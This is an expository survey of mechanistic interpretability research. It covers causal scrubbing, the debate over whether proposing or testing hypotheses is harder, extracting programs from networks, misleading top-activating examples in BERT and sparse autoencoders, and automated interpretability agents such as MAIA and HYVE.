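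The match between the hypothesis and the network implies many predictions about which activations can be swapped. If a node represents the answer to a yes-or-no question, its activations on any two inputs with the same answer should be interchangeable. If a node has no match, its activation should be replaceable with its activation on any other input. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements at once as the hypothesis permits, then measures how well the network still performs.

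In one of Redwood Research's illustrations, a network receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that node A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, node B checks whether the second is, and node D checks whether at least one of those answers is yes. Under this hypothesis, node C and the third number don't matter.

Suppose the input is (5, 6, 7), for which the right output is yes. The procedure works backwards from the output and draws a random replacement input for each node, subject to the hypothesis. One possible set of draws is:

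| Node | What the replacement has to match | Input drawn |
|---|---|---|
| D | At least one of the first two numbers is above 3, as in (5, 6, 7) | (1, 9, 2) |
| A | The first number is not above 3, as in (1, 9, 2) | (2, 7, 8) |
| B | The second number is above 3, as in (1, 9, 2) | (0, 4, 1) |
| C | Nothing | (9, 0, 6) |

The network now computes D from A's activation when the first number is 2, B's activation when the second number is 4, and C's activation on an unrelated input. The second and third numbers that feed into A come from another random input, because they shouldn't affect A. None of the original numbers is left, but if the hypothesis is correct, the output should still be yes.

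Suppose A really responds only to first numbers from 4 to 10, and C detects larger ones. The untouched network gives the right output for (12, 1, 0). After scrubbing, C's activation comes from an unrelated input. If the draws for A and B have a first number above 10 and a small second one, nothing in the network reliably signals the large first number, and the output will often be wrong. Over many inputs, these errors show that the hypothesis is incomplete.

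The score compares three values of the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its outputs are:

performance recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)

The shuffled loss is what the network would get if someone randomly reassigned the right answers among the inputs. A correct hypothesis should recover close to 100%.

Redwood Research replaces a node's activation with one from another input, rather than with zero or the node's average, because the claim under test is that the node carries no relevant information about the original input. The average may be a value that the node never takes in practice, and the rest of the network may respond to it unpredictably.

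### What survived the scrubbing

The team tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. They believed that three attention heads passed on the important information. Two checked that the string began with an opening bracket and had as many opening brackets as closing ones. The third checked that no closing bracket came before its partner. This hypothesis was nearly right, recovering 93% of the performance. When the researchers also specified how the heads obtained their information, which allowed many more replacements, the figure fell to 72% because the more detailed hypothesis had left something out.

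They also studied induction heads, which continue repeated text. If "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier in a passage, an induction head helps the model predict "Potter" when "Harry" appears again. In the simplest account, the head finds an earlier copy of the current token and copies the token that came right after it. This account recovered only 35% of the performance when tested on a two-layer model. The researchers raised the figure to 86% by revising the hypothesis. One change was to let the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one.

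Researchers at Redwood Research could see from the score of 35% that their hypothesis was missing something, but they had to work out what it was themselves because causal scrubbing does not supply hypotheses. They hoped that algorithms might search for hypotheses within a space that people had specified, or that trained models might write them.

The method can't reject every false hypothesis either. For example, it can't distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the dataset. A hypothesis can also score too well if it leaves out components that work against the behaviour, such as the negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small, because scrubbing removes their effect along with everything else the researcher considers irrelevant.

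Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later described its main contribution as negative results about interpretability. He came to think that researchers would never produce very faithful explanations of anything beyond toy networks, and the team gave up interpretability work within months. Another researcher replied that the method had been useful on tiny models, where it largely confirmed a published account of modular arithmetic. The low scores elsewhere count against the view that testing is the hard part, because researchers had a demanding test and few hypotheses that could pass it. But as with labels that all score badly, there may be no short explanation to find, in which case neither better tests nor better hypotheses would help.

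### Casper's case that proposing is harder

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher at MIT, argued that people working on AI safety were avoiding the hard part of interpretability, which is proposing mechanisms. He expected methods such as causal scrubbing to make testing them manageable. He considered proposing a mechanism harder because it amounts to writing a program. Inferring the mechanism from a network's inputs and outputs is program synthesis, the task of finding a program that fits given examples or meets a specification. Inferring it from the weights is closer to translating between programming languages, with undocumented numbers as the source language. Computer scientists had studied both problems for decades without finding methods that scaled to large programs.

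Casper thought published successes hid this difficulty. Researchers had explained how networks detect curves in images, continue repeated text, do modular addition and identify the recipient in a sentence about giving. In his view, they succeeded because a person could easily guess how each task might be done. But people use neural networks precisely for tasks they can't write a program for. The papers also didn't explain how the researchers had chosen their tasks, so a reader couldn't rule out that they had tried several and kept the one that worked.

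This criticism fits curve detectors better than it fits modular addition. Most people would expect a curve detector to combine edge detectors, as it does, but few would expect a network to add numbers by combining waves. Modular addition still supports Casper's broader claim that the right hypothesis can be hard to think of.

He also gave a counterexample to Wang and colleagues' account of GPT-2 small, in which the model discards repeated names and outputs the remaining one. In his example, Alice reminds Bob that Charlie has a birthday and wants roller skates, and Bob then gives a pair to somebody. Bob and Charlie are each named twice, so the published procedure would output "Alice", but GPT-2 small correctly outputs "Charlie".

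Wang and colleagues studied only sentences built from their own templates, so the example doesn't refute their account of those sentences. But it shows that the model can choose a name in some other way, which those sentences didn't require. That method may be crude too. "Charlie" is also the most recent name apart from Bob's, and one sentence isn't enough to tell whether GPT-2 small picks the name on that basis or keeps track of who wants the skates.

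Casper concluded that automating the proposal of mechanisms was the only hope for explaining large networks. One reader replied that full automation was too strict a requirement, because human thought is so useful. It would be enough to combine human and algorithmic work so that the amount of human work grew very slowly with the size of the network, for example logarithmically. A network with a billion components would then take one and a half times as much human work as one with a million, instead of perhaps a thousand times as much. Another reader thought full automation would still be best because it would allow the fastest cycle of trial and revision.

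Another objection was that scientists have often found theories that work on real problems by solving toy ones. Casper agreed in general but replied that toy problems in interpretability leave out the difficult step, since a person can write the program without help. He compared working on such problems to writing small search and arithmetic programs by hand and calling this progress on program synthesis.

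### Hanson's logic of discovery

If proposing hypotheses is the hard part, it would help to have rules for doing it. Popper thought that there could be no such rules, but in the 1950s the American philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson tried to describe a logic of discovery, building on Peirce's idea of abduction. His schema has three steps:

1. Someone encounters a surprising phenomenon.
2. The phenomenon would not be surprising if a hypothesis of type *H* were true.
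3. So there is good reason to develop a hypothesis of type *H*.

Hanson's best-known example was Kepler's discovery that Mars moves in an ellipse, although philosophers now widely agree that he misdescribed how Kepler found it.

One objection is that the schema allows too many hypotheses. A researcher would have the same reason to develop each of the five candidates for the city neuron, and countless others. Another objection is that *H* already appears in the second step, so the schema doesn't explain how anyone came to think of it. Hanson had described how a scientist judges whether an idea is worth pursuing, which happens after the scientist has thought of the idea, and Popper believed logic couldn't capture how that first thought occurs.

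The AI pioneer Herbert Simon and his colleagues treated discovery as a search. Their programs applied permitted operations to what was already known and used rules of thumb to choose what to try next. One program, BACON, looked for regularities in tables of numbers and recovered Kepler's third law, which relates the length of a planet's year to its distance from the sun. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that a computer was limited to the concepts in the language it was given and could not devise new ones.

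Hempel's objection matters for neurons because a search over existing concepts may never find the properties that a neuron's behaviour depends on. Suppose it depends on five yes-or-no properties of the input. These have 32 possible combinations, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules for when the neuron activates. But if the neuron behaves consistently and the researcher knows which five properties to vary, 32 experiments are enough to find the right rule, one for each combination.

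### Turning small networks into code

A year after Casper's argument, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to automate the proposal of mechanisms. *Opening the AI black box* presents their system, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), which turns a small trained network into a Python program without human help.

MIPS works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a vector called the hidden state. At step *i*, the network combines the previous state with the new item *xᵢ*, then computes an output *yᵢ*:

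*hᵢ* = *f*(*hᵢ₋₁*, *xᵢ*)

*yᵢ* = *g*(*hᵢ*)

MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can learn the task perfectly and rewrites its weights in a simpler, equivalent form. It then records the hidden states on many inputs. In tasks about whole numbers, these states often form tight clusters, and MIPS tries to assign each cluster a whole number or a string of bits. Suppose the states lie at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can relabel the states as 1, 2, 4 and 5. Multiplying each label by 1.5 and adding 0.2 gives back the original values. Finally, MIPS lists which state follows from each combination of state and input, and searches for the simplest formula that fits the list.

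For a network trained to add binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS represented with two bits. In each column, the resulting program adds the two digits and the carry from the previous column. It outputs 1 if the total is odd, and carries 1 to the next column if the total is more than 1. This is the standard ripple-carry method, which MIPS recovered without any examples of human code. Michaud and colleagues proved that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers, including ones outside the test set.

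MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model at the time, solved 30 but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. The comparison was loose because GPT-4 Turbo never saw the networks and had three attempts to infer each rule from ten input-output examples. Michaud and colleagues had also dropped every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly.

Programs for tasks like these are very easy to test, since anyone can run them and compare the outputs. The other 30 tasks are evidence for Casper's view because MIPS failed on them before there was a correct hypothesis to test. In some cases, noise put a few wrong entries in the list of states, and the search couldn't find a formula that fit the list, even though a person could see the intended rule. In others, such as finding the most frequent number so far, the network used a continuous quantity but MIPS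 could describe it only with whole numbers and bits, which is the limitation Hempel had in mind.

### From special networks to ordinary transformers

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, made the problem easier by designing a transformer in which each attention head learns to copy a single value from one position and each small MLP usually combines only two numbers. The heads have so little freedom that the system needs to test only two hypotheses for each one: that it copies from a fixed number of steps back, or that it copies the largest or smallest value in a recent stretch. The system then searches for a formula for each MLP. The extracted programs reached full accuracy on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, compared with 21 for MIPS. The system also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object.

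Their work also shows the risk of guessing a mechanism from the task. To find the larger of two numbers *a* and *b*, the network normally starts with *b* and adds *a* − *b* if that difference is positive. When the researchers removed the MLPs, the network learned to attend to the larger number and copy it. Someone who knew only the task could have proposed either mechanism.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) studied small transformers trained in the ordinary way. They proved that if one kind of layer can be simplified without changing the results, the network can be translated exactly into a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. For one network that finds the most frequent character in a string, the translation ran to 16,201,616 lines. After their system removed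 everything that made little difference to the output, three lines remained, which measure how often each character occurs and favour the most frequent.

Reichenbach's principle doesn't quite fit this method, because the long program gets support from its origin, much as Bacon and Newton would have wanted. The program is an exact translation of the network, so it needs testing only once the system shortens it. Huang and colleagues counted a short program as successful if it matched the network's answers on at least 90% of inputs.

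The method worked for all eight algorithmic tasks on which a network trained on short inputs could also handle inputs up to three times as long. It also worked for nine of the 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by rules) on which a network could do this. It failed for every network that couldn't handle longer inputs. Huang and colleagues think these networks probably have no short program to find, but acknowledge that the method can also miss one that exists.

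For larger models, researchers have had language models propose the programs. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, showed Claude Sonnet 4 where an attention head attended in a set of simple stories and asked it for Python code to reproduce the pattern. This produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, for about $150. They scored each program by how much its predicted attention overlapped with the head's real attention, where 1 is a perfect match.

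Among the programs written for all the heads in a model, the best match for a given head was almost always one written for a different head. This was true of 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 small and 99.9% in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. In TinyLlama, using the best match raised the average overlap from 0.28 to 0.67, well beyond the small improvement that often comes from having so many programs to choose from. This is good evidence that the origin of a hypothesis can be a poor guide to its value. It also shows that the program Claude wrote for a head was usually far from the best available, so scoring worked well only because the pool of programs was large and varied.

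The test was less demanding than it looks. Hayes and colleagues replaced heads with programs, starting with the best matches, and accuracy on question-answering tests fell little until they had replaced 30–40% of the heads. But deleting the same heads did about as little harm until roughly half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Programs of the wrong type did far more damage than deletion, so the test can detect a bad hypothesis, but it can't show that a good one describes anything important when the model performs about as well without the head.

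Newer models can sometimes propose a whole mechanism from the weights alone. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout, but did not let them run the network. Within about six minutes, each had written a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both worked out that the network predicts where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, ignoring the bricks.

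This network was unusually easy to read because Astra had written its weights directly, without training, and only 815 of the 20,486 were nonzero. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games, Astra recovered where things were on the board but mostly missed how the game worked, such as which action did what. It often named a familiar game whose rules didn't fit. Casper's doubts about translation therefore no longer hold for networks that already resemble a written program, but these results support those doubts for trained networks, even small ones.

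### Observations that would favour each view

Reichenbach and Casper could both be right, since good hypotheses can be scarce even if the origin of a hypothesis is no evidence for it. The practical disagreement is over whether researchers would gain more from better tests or better hypotheses.

Testing would seem to be the harder part if researchers looked back at explanations that had turned out to be false and found that the correct one had usually been on their list. Evidence for this view would also be stronger if hypotheses generated in bulk with little effort did as well, after strict testing, as those that experts had developed carefully.

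If researchers keep rejecting candidates with a test they trust, and then a new one passes easily, the hard part was proposing the right hypothesis. The improvement in score from 35% to 86% for induction heads is a modest example. The same pattern would be more convincing in networks whose builders know the mechanism, because the low scores couldn't then mean that no short explanation exists.

Researchers could also use such networks to compare the two steps directly. One group could receive a list of hypotheses that includes the true mechanism and use ordinary tests to identify it. Another could receive no list but be told immediately whether each hypothesis they propose is correct. If the first group found the mechanism more often, proposing hypotheses would be the main obstacle, and if the second group did, testing would be. Language models can now write small networks for such experiments,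 though Goworek and colleagues caution that researchers would still have to establish whether the results apply to ordinarily trained networks.

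## Whether strongly activating examples suggest the right hypothesis

Most hypotheses about a component come from a person or a language model reading the inputs that activate it most strongly. If those inputs tend to suggest the wrong idea, researchers start with a poor list of hypotheses to test. The best-known evidence that this happens comes from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018.

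### One neuron with three apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences through BERT. The sentences came from four datasets: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT's final layer represents each sentence with 768 numbers. They treated each number as the activation of one neuron and looked for the sentences where it was highest.

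Neuron 221 looked easy to interpret because its top sentences had a clear pattern in each of three datasets, but none of these patterns would lead a reader to expect the other two. On Quora, its top sentences asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, which suggests that it responds to song titles or to questions of that form. On the question-answering passages, its top sentences began with dates and reported events, such as a football club's talks about a new stadium. In its top sentences from the novels, characters took out a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie.

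To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues judged sets of ten sentences. Of these sets, 25 strongly activated a neuron, 29 were drawn at random, and 33 came from random directions, each an arbitrary mixture of all 768 neurons. Two people judged each set, knowing which dataset it came from but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

| Ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
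|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating for a neuron | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top-activating for a random direction | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Drawn at random | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The annotators agreed on a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets but only 14% of the random sets, so they weren't simply seeing patterns everywhere. Each dataset had only five to eight neuron sets, but the gap is too large for the small sample to explain. However, the patterns changed with the dataset, and a neuron had 2.5 different ones on average.

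When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's ten highest activations in one dataset with its ten highest in another, the two ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other cases, every top sentence from one dataset activated the neuron more weakly than every top sentence from the other. Some of the conflicting patterns may therefore come from datasets that contain little of what the neuron responds to.

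### Why the patterns appear

Bolukbasi and colleagues blame the datasets, the way BERT arranges sentences, and the annotators. Each dataset covers a narrow part of the language, and BERT represents sentences from the four datasets so differently that a simple classifier could usually identify which one a sentence came from. The most strongly activating sentences in each dataset therefore reflect what that dataset happens to contain. Similarly, the northernmost villages in Italy have German speakers and those in Finland have Sámi speakers, but latitude doesn't represent either language.

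This explains why the patterns differ, but not why they occur. BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the sentences at the far end of any direction are often neighbours that share a topic. To test this, the researchers measured how closely the similarities among a set's top sentences matched the similarities between those sentences and their nearest neighbours. The match averaged 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one. The difference supports the explanation, but both averages are low on a scale from 0 to 1, so they don't show that it accounts for most of the patterns.

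The annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets, sometimes more than one in the same set.

Some of BERT's neurons do carry information that holds across datasets. The researchers divided each neuron's activations into five bands and counted how often 915 common tokens appeared in each. For about 1.6% of neuron-token pairs, the token became steadily more common in all four datasets as activation rose, or steadily less common in all four. This would almost never happen if the order of the bands were random. But the tokens that most often showed this pattern were quotation marks and words such as "can", "is" and "are". Someone reading ten sentences about songs would be unlikely to notice how often "can" appears.

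### Later work on language models

The experiment used one number per sentence from the last layer of a single model, whereas most researchers now study activations token by token. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked only informally at earlier layers and left other models for later work.

Researchers have since made the same kind of mistake elsewhere. For example, they labeled a head in GPT-2 small a "negative name mover", which fitted the sentences they had studied but proved too narrow on ordinary web text. This mistake was milder than the one involving three unrelated meanings.

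In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) give reasons why some neurons may avoid the problem. They studied "next-token neurons" in GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open language models. Each such neuron's output weights match one particular word, such as "go", so its role is less likely to change with the topic. They also drew their prompts from the Pile, a collection that includes code, books and academic writing. Each of the 50 sets of top prompts they checked came from at least two of the Pile's component datasets, and 36 came from four or more.

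A pattern that holds in both code and novels is less likely to be an accident of one dataset. But Neo and colleagues didn't compare the datasets separately, which the BERT study did. They acknowledge that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text.

### Arbitrary directions also look meaningful

The 82% for random directions in BERT agrees with an older result from image models. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most activated single neurons and those that most activated random mixtures of neurons, starting with a network trained on handwritten digits. The images for a random mixture resembled one another in much the same way as those for a single neuron, and the researchers concluded that single neurons were no better than random mixtures for studying what a layer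 represents.

Bau and colleagues later reached a different conclusion, because random mixtures of channels matched far fewer of their labelled concepts. Both results can be right. A few top images may look alike for almost any direction, but Bau and colleagues required a closer match across a whole dataset of labelled images, which is much rarer.

Sparse autoencoders are supposed to find better directions than chance would. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Google's Gemma 2 2B by holding parts of an autoencoder at or near random values while training the rest. GPT-4o mini labelled each feature from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly, then used the label to predict which of 100 new passages would activate it. Half of the new passages activated the feature, so guessing would score about 0.50. A fully trained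 autoencoder scored 0.90. An autoencoder whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting points scored 0.88, and its labels included ones as abstract as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

This comparison undermines the labels less than it seems to, because training could still adjust when each feature activated, which is what the labels describe. When Korznikov and colleagues instead used fixed random weights to determine which inputs activate a feature, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents something in the network, but arbitrary activation patterns are usually harder to label than learned ones.

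### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the trained weights of Pythia models with random numbers of similar size. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they kept the trained vector for each token and randomized everything after it, and in another they randomized those vectors too. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations.

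As a control, they used the trained network but gave every token a fresh random vector each time it occurred, so that the activations carried no consistent information about the text. Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder. The researchers scored the labels by fuzzing, the test that uses marked tokens. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

The scores for trained and randomized networks were much closer to each other than to the control. Some features from the largest model show why. Those from the randomized network come from the version that kept the token vectors.

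| Network | Label, shortened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | The colour "black" | 0.993 |
| Trained | Numbers used as identifiers | 0.957 |
| Randomized | The token "record" | 0.969 |
| Randomized | The token "ol" in various words | 0.926 |
| Randomized | Body parts or objects held in the hand | 0.917 |
| Control | Articles, prepositions and suffixes | 0.503 |

Heap and colleagues print ten randomly chosen features from layers 0 to 16 for each of these networks. The features' scores average 0.92 for the trained network, 0.83 for the randomized one and 0.51 for the control. Ten features are too few to measure the gap between the first two averages well, but a score of 0.9 doesn't show that a feature came from a trained network.

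The "record" label is probably correct. A random network still turns the same token into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can pick out the word "record". It would be a mistake to infer that the network had learned to do something with records during training.

Other labels are also wrong about the input. Three of the five passages shown for the "body parts" feature contain the phrase "on the other hand", so the feature seems to respond to the word "hand" in any sense. The examples for the "ol" feature share the ending "unted", as in "haunted" and "undaunted". Its label also mentions that the token often comes at the end of a word, which may be why the label scored so well.

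Features in randomized networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, even in late layers, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these still had accurate labels. A label that covers many different words is therefore better evidence of learning than a label that names one word. Heap and colleagues conclude only that average label scores can't show that autoencoders find something in trained networks, not that autoencoders find nothing there.

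### Extremes, familiar ideas and shared properties

Top-activating inputs can also be unusual inputs. In the Quora dataset, the 1% of sentences whose BERT representations were farthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top sentence for 56 neurons. Someone who read those neurons' lists separately might easily conclude that many of them respond to rap. But outliers don't fully explain the illusion, which persisted after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

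Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), cite work showing that people can also manipulate explanations based only on a neuron's highest activations. They hope that explanations covering its whole range of activations will be harder to manipulate.

Readers tend to notice familiar patterns in examples and can miss others. GPT-4 did this when Neo and colleagues asked it to explain attention heads. Some heads were active only when a phrase appeared for the second time and its next word was about to follow, as in a passage that contained "huge amounts of money to go there" twice. Each passage repeated a different phrase, so the passages had no topic in common. GPT-4 was good at spotting meanings and phrases that passages shared, but it missed the repetition within each passage and proposed that one such head responded to "a more complex context".

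The hypothesis proposed from strongly activating examples was sometimes passage length rather than a repeated phrase. The active passages were longer, often because of how the researchers had prepared them. They had cut words from the start of each passage for as long as the neuron kept at least 80% of its activation. A passage that depends on a repeated phrase probably stays long because it has to keep both copies. Length and repetition then occur together in the examples, so reading them can't show which one the neuron responds to. To find out, a researcher would have to add irrelevant words to a passage without a repeated phrase, or shorten a passage while keeping its repeated phrase.

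Comparing active and inactive examples can help when the pattern is in the wording. One attention head was active before the final "as" in "as early as" and "as high as" but not in "such as" or "so long as". From this contrast, GPT-4 proposed that the head responds to phrases that give an approximate time, a range or a comparison. But averaged over the heads studied in GPT-2 Large, GPT-4's explanations scored only 0.575 at predicting which new passages would activate a head, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

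### Testing the whole range of activations

If the top examples are unrepresentative, researchers can test a label on the rest. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues rescored their labels on randomly chosen text to see whether a description of the top examples also predicted ordinary activations. They concluded that their high scores weren't due only to testing on top examples. However, random text is a weak test for features that rarely activate.

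Zhang and Wang designed a test that covers the activation range evenly. They sort a feature's inputs into low, medium and high activation, take one from each group, and ask a language model to rank the three by activation using only the feature's label. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. They checked the method on 80 artificial features by writing a second, incorrect label for each that swapped the high and medium inputs. Their test identified the correct label for all 80 features, while tests based only on whether a feature activates did so for at most 22.

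They then applied it to more than 600 sparse autoencoders, ranking features by their average share of total activation. For the top quarter, labels gave the right order 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap was small, appeared in about 65% of the autoencoders, and was statistically significant for five of the seven designs. It gives researchers a reason to check the labels of the most active features separately, but it doesn't suggest that those features are uninterpretable.

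These features are also often redundant, which is a larger problem and can't be seen from activating examples. In the median autoencoder, features in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature, judged by the directions they add to the network's activations. For example, in one autoencoder for a small Pythia model, one feature activated on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first activated 316 times and the second 57 times, but they activated together only seven times, so anyone reading examples would give them different labels.

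But when Zhang and Wang added each feature's direction to the network's activations on 18 prompts, both directions usually made the word "aim" more likely and had very similar effects on the output. The two labels would describe the inputs accurately but suggest that the features have different functions, when they may have the same one.

### Generating new examples with SIEVE

A researcher can also create inputs to fit a hypothesis and see whether they activate the component. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, automated this for image classifiers with a system called SIEVE. It studies neurons in the second-to-last layer and works as follows:

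1. It runs a set of photographs through the network and compares each neuron's 99th-percentile activation with its median. If the ratio is below a threshold, usually 10, it drops the neuron for lacking a distinctive response. Otherwise it keeps the top 20 images.
2. It crops each image to the region that activates the neuron most, then clusters the crops, so that a neuron with two unrelated roles can have two sets of examples.
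3. For each cluster, it uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to choose the two best-fitting concepts from a fixed list.
4. It gives each concept to an image generator such as Stable Diffusion, which produces new pictures of it.
5. It runs the new pictures through the network and calculates the activation rate:

activation rate = (generated images that activate the neuron above *T*) / (all generated images)

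Here *T* is the level that only 1% of the original photographs exceed.

Neuron 162 in ResNet-18, a small image classifier, shows why the last two steps are useful. Its top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Generated pictures of beards activated it at a rate of 0.26 and generated pictures of curly coats at a rate of 0.98, which strongly favours the second hypothesis. Still, 0.26 is 26 times the rate for the original photographs, so beards may be related to what the neuron detects, perhaps because they are often curly.

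On the larger ResNet-50, SIEVE's concepts had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method that also matches neurons to listed concepts. This comparison somewhat overstates SIEVE's advantage, because Ji and colleagues discard every concept whose activation rate is below the initial average and then recalculate the average from the rest, which is bound to raise it. Without this verification step, the average was 73%. About half of the advantage over CLIP-Dissect therefore comes from choosing and clustering the examples better, and the other half from removing concepts that failed verification.

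The generator must also be able to produce images like those the network was trained on. For a network trained on satellite images, SIEVE's average fell to 75%, and Ji and colleagues show that the generated images looked quite different from real aerial views.

SIEVE's hypotheses still come from a fixed list, which limits it in the same way as Bau and colleagues' method. The activation rate also measures only whether pictures of a concept activate the neuron, not what else does, which is the weakness of positive tests that Klayman and Ha described. If neuron 162 responds to any curly texture, pictures of curly coats would still score close to 1. To find out, a researcher would need to generate pictures of curly things that aren't animals, such as woollen rugs or wood shavings.

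### What examples can rule out

Top-activating examples can rule out hypotheses that are too narrow to cover them. Examples from several datasets rule out more, which is why Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using more than one dataset. If the Wikipedia sentences activate neuron 221 about as strongly as the questions about songs do, then "song titles" is at best part of the answer. But strongly activating examples can't show that a hypothesis is too broad, because a hypothesis that is too broad still covers them all.

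The nine sentences that Bolukbasi and colleagues quote for neuron 221 all contain a proper name, such as Eric Clapton, Everton or Lara. The neuron may therefore respond to sentences that name someone or something, a reasonable hypothesis that fits all three datasets. But the quoted sentences could all contain names even if the neuron had nothing to do with names, because names are common in questions about songs, in encyclopedias and in novels. A researcher could test the hypothesis by replacing the names with pronouns to see whether the activation falls, and by looking for sentences full of names that don't activate the neuron.

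## How well AI agents propose and revise hypotheses

A language model that can run code on a neural network could design and carry out simple experiments without help, such as replacing names with pronouns to see whether a neuron's activation falls. Researchers call a system that works this way an agent. Unlike most labelling systems, an agent chooses its own evidence, so it can discover that a hypothesis is wrong and propose another.

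Two projects started this line of work. In 2023 Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues published FIND, a benchmark that scores written descriptions of black-box functions, for which only the inputs and outputs are visible. In 2024 much of the same team introduced MAIA (a multimodal automated interpretability agent), which studies the neurons of image models. *AnyBottle* (2026) reuses MAIA with a compact set of instructions that shows how the agent works. The agent can look at the photographs that most activate a neuron, generate new pictures, edit existing ones and measure the neuron's activation on any of them. If the top photographs show dogs on grass, for example, it can replace the grass with sand. It runs a few small tests, updates its hypotheses and repeats, and must give an answer after 25 rounds.

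Describing neurons with an agent costs more than labelling them in one pass. *Beyond Top Activations* reran MAIA with GPT-4o, and describing 100 neurons cost about $65 in one image model and $116 in another. These figures include second attempts at neurons for which the first run produced no description, about 10 in the first model and 20 in the second. Choi and colleagues paid less than five cents per neuron for labels.

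### HYVE's loop of observation, hypothesis and test

HYVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), the agent that Khan and colleagues built, works on circuits that researchers have already located in a transformer. It takes one component at a time, either an attention head or an MLP layer, and goes through three steps:

1. **Observe.** The agent plans what to measure, writes code to record activations or attention patterns, and summarizes the results.
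2. **Hypothesize.** It proposes a single hypothesis that fits what it observed.
3. **Validate.** It designs an intervention, such as ablation or activation patching, runs it, and decides whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis. Its instructions are to choose "refute" when the result is unclear.

After a refutation, the agent returns to the second step with the rejected hypothesis in its notes. It can try up to three hypotheses per component. If none passes, it keeps the last one as a tentative answer.

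Khan and colleagues needed components with known functions to score the agent, so they used 84 small transformers that other researchers had made from short RASP programs. Those researchers had then retrained the transformers so that the weights looked more natural but each part kept its role. The transformers' tasks include counting, sorting and flagging spam words. Khan and colleagues wrote a reference description for each of the 163 components and assigned each component to one of five types, such as "detects a property of one token" or "summarizes several positions".

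One of the transformers computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its language model, HYVE observed that the first MLP layer's output was nearly the same for every letter except "x", for which it was very different. It proposed that the layer detects "x". It then swapped the layer's output on an "x" with its output on another letter, and the transformer's output changed almost exactly as if the letter itself had changed.

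Khan and colleagues ran HYVE with four language models:

| Model | Component type correct | Description score (0 to 1) | Task identified | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The percentages for component type make the agents look more capable than they are, because three of the five types occur only in MLP layers and the other two only in attention heads. An agent that ignored all the evidence and always named the most common type for MLP layers and the most common type for attention heads would be right 64% of the time, only slightly less often than Qwen.

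An agent can also identify a circuit's task without understanding its components, because it sees five examples of inputs and outputs. HYVE's instructions tell it to trust the examples if they conflict with the mechanism it has found. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without HYVE's three steps. It identified the task as often as HYVE did, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the network.

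The description score is therefore the best measure of whether the agents found the right hypothesis about a component. Two language models compared each description with the reference, giving 1 for a correct description, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for a wrong one, and the lower of their two scores counted. On this strict measure, the best two models tested as agents scored a little over half the maximum.

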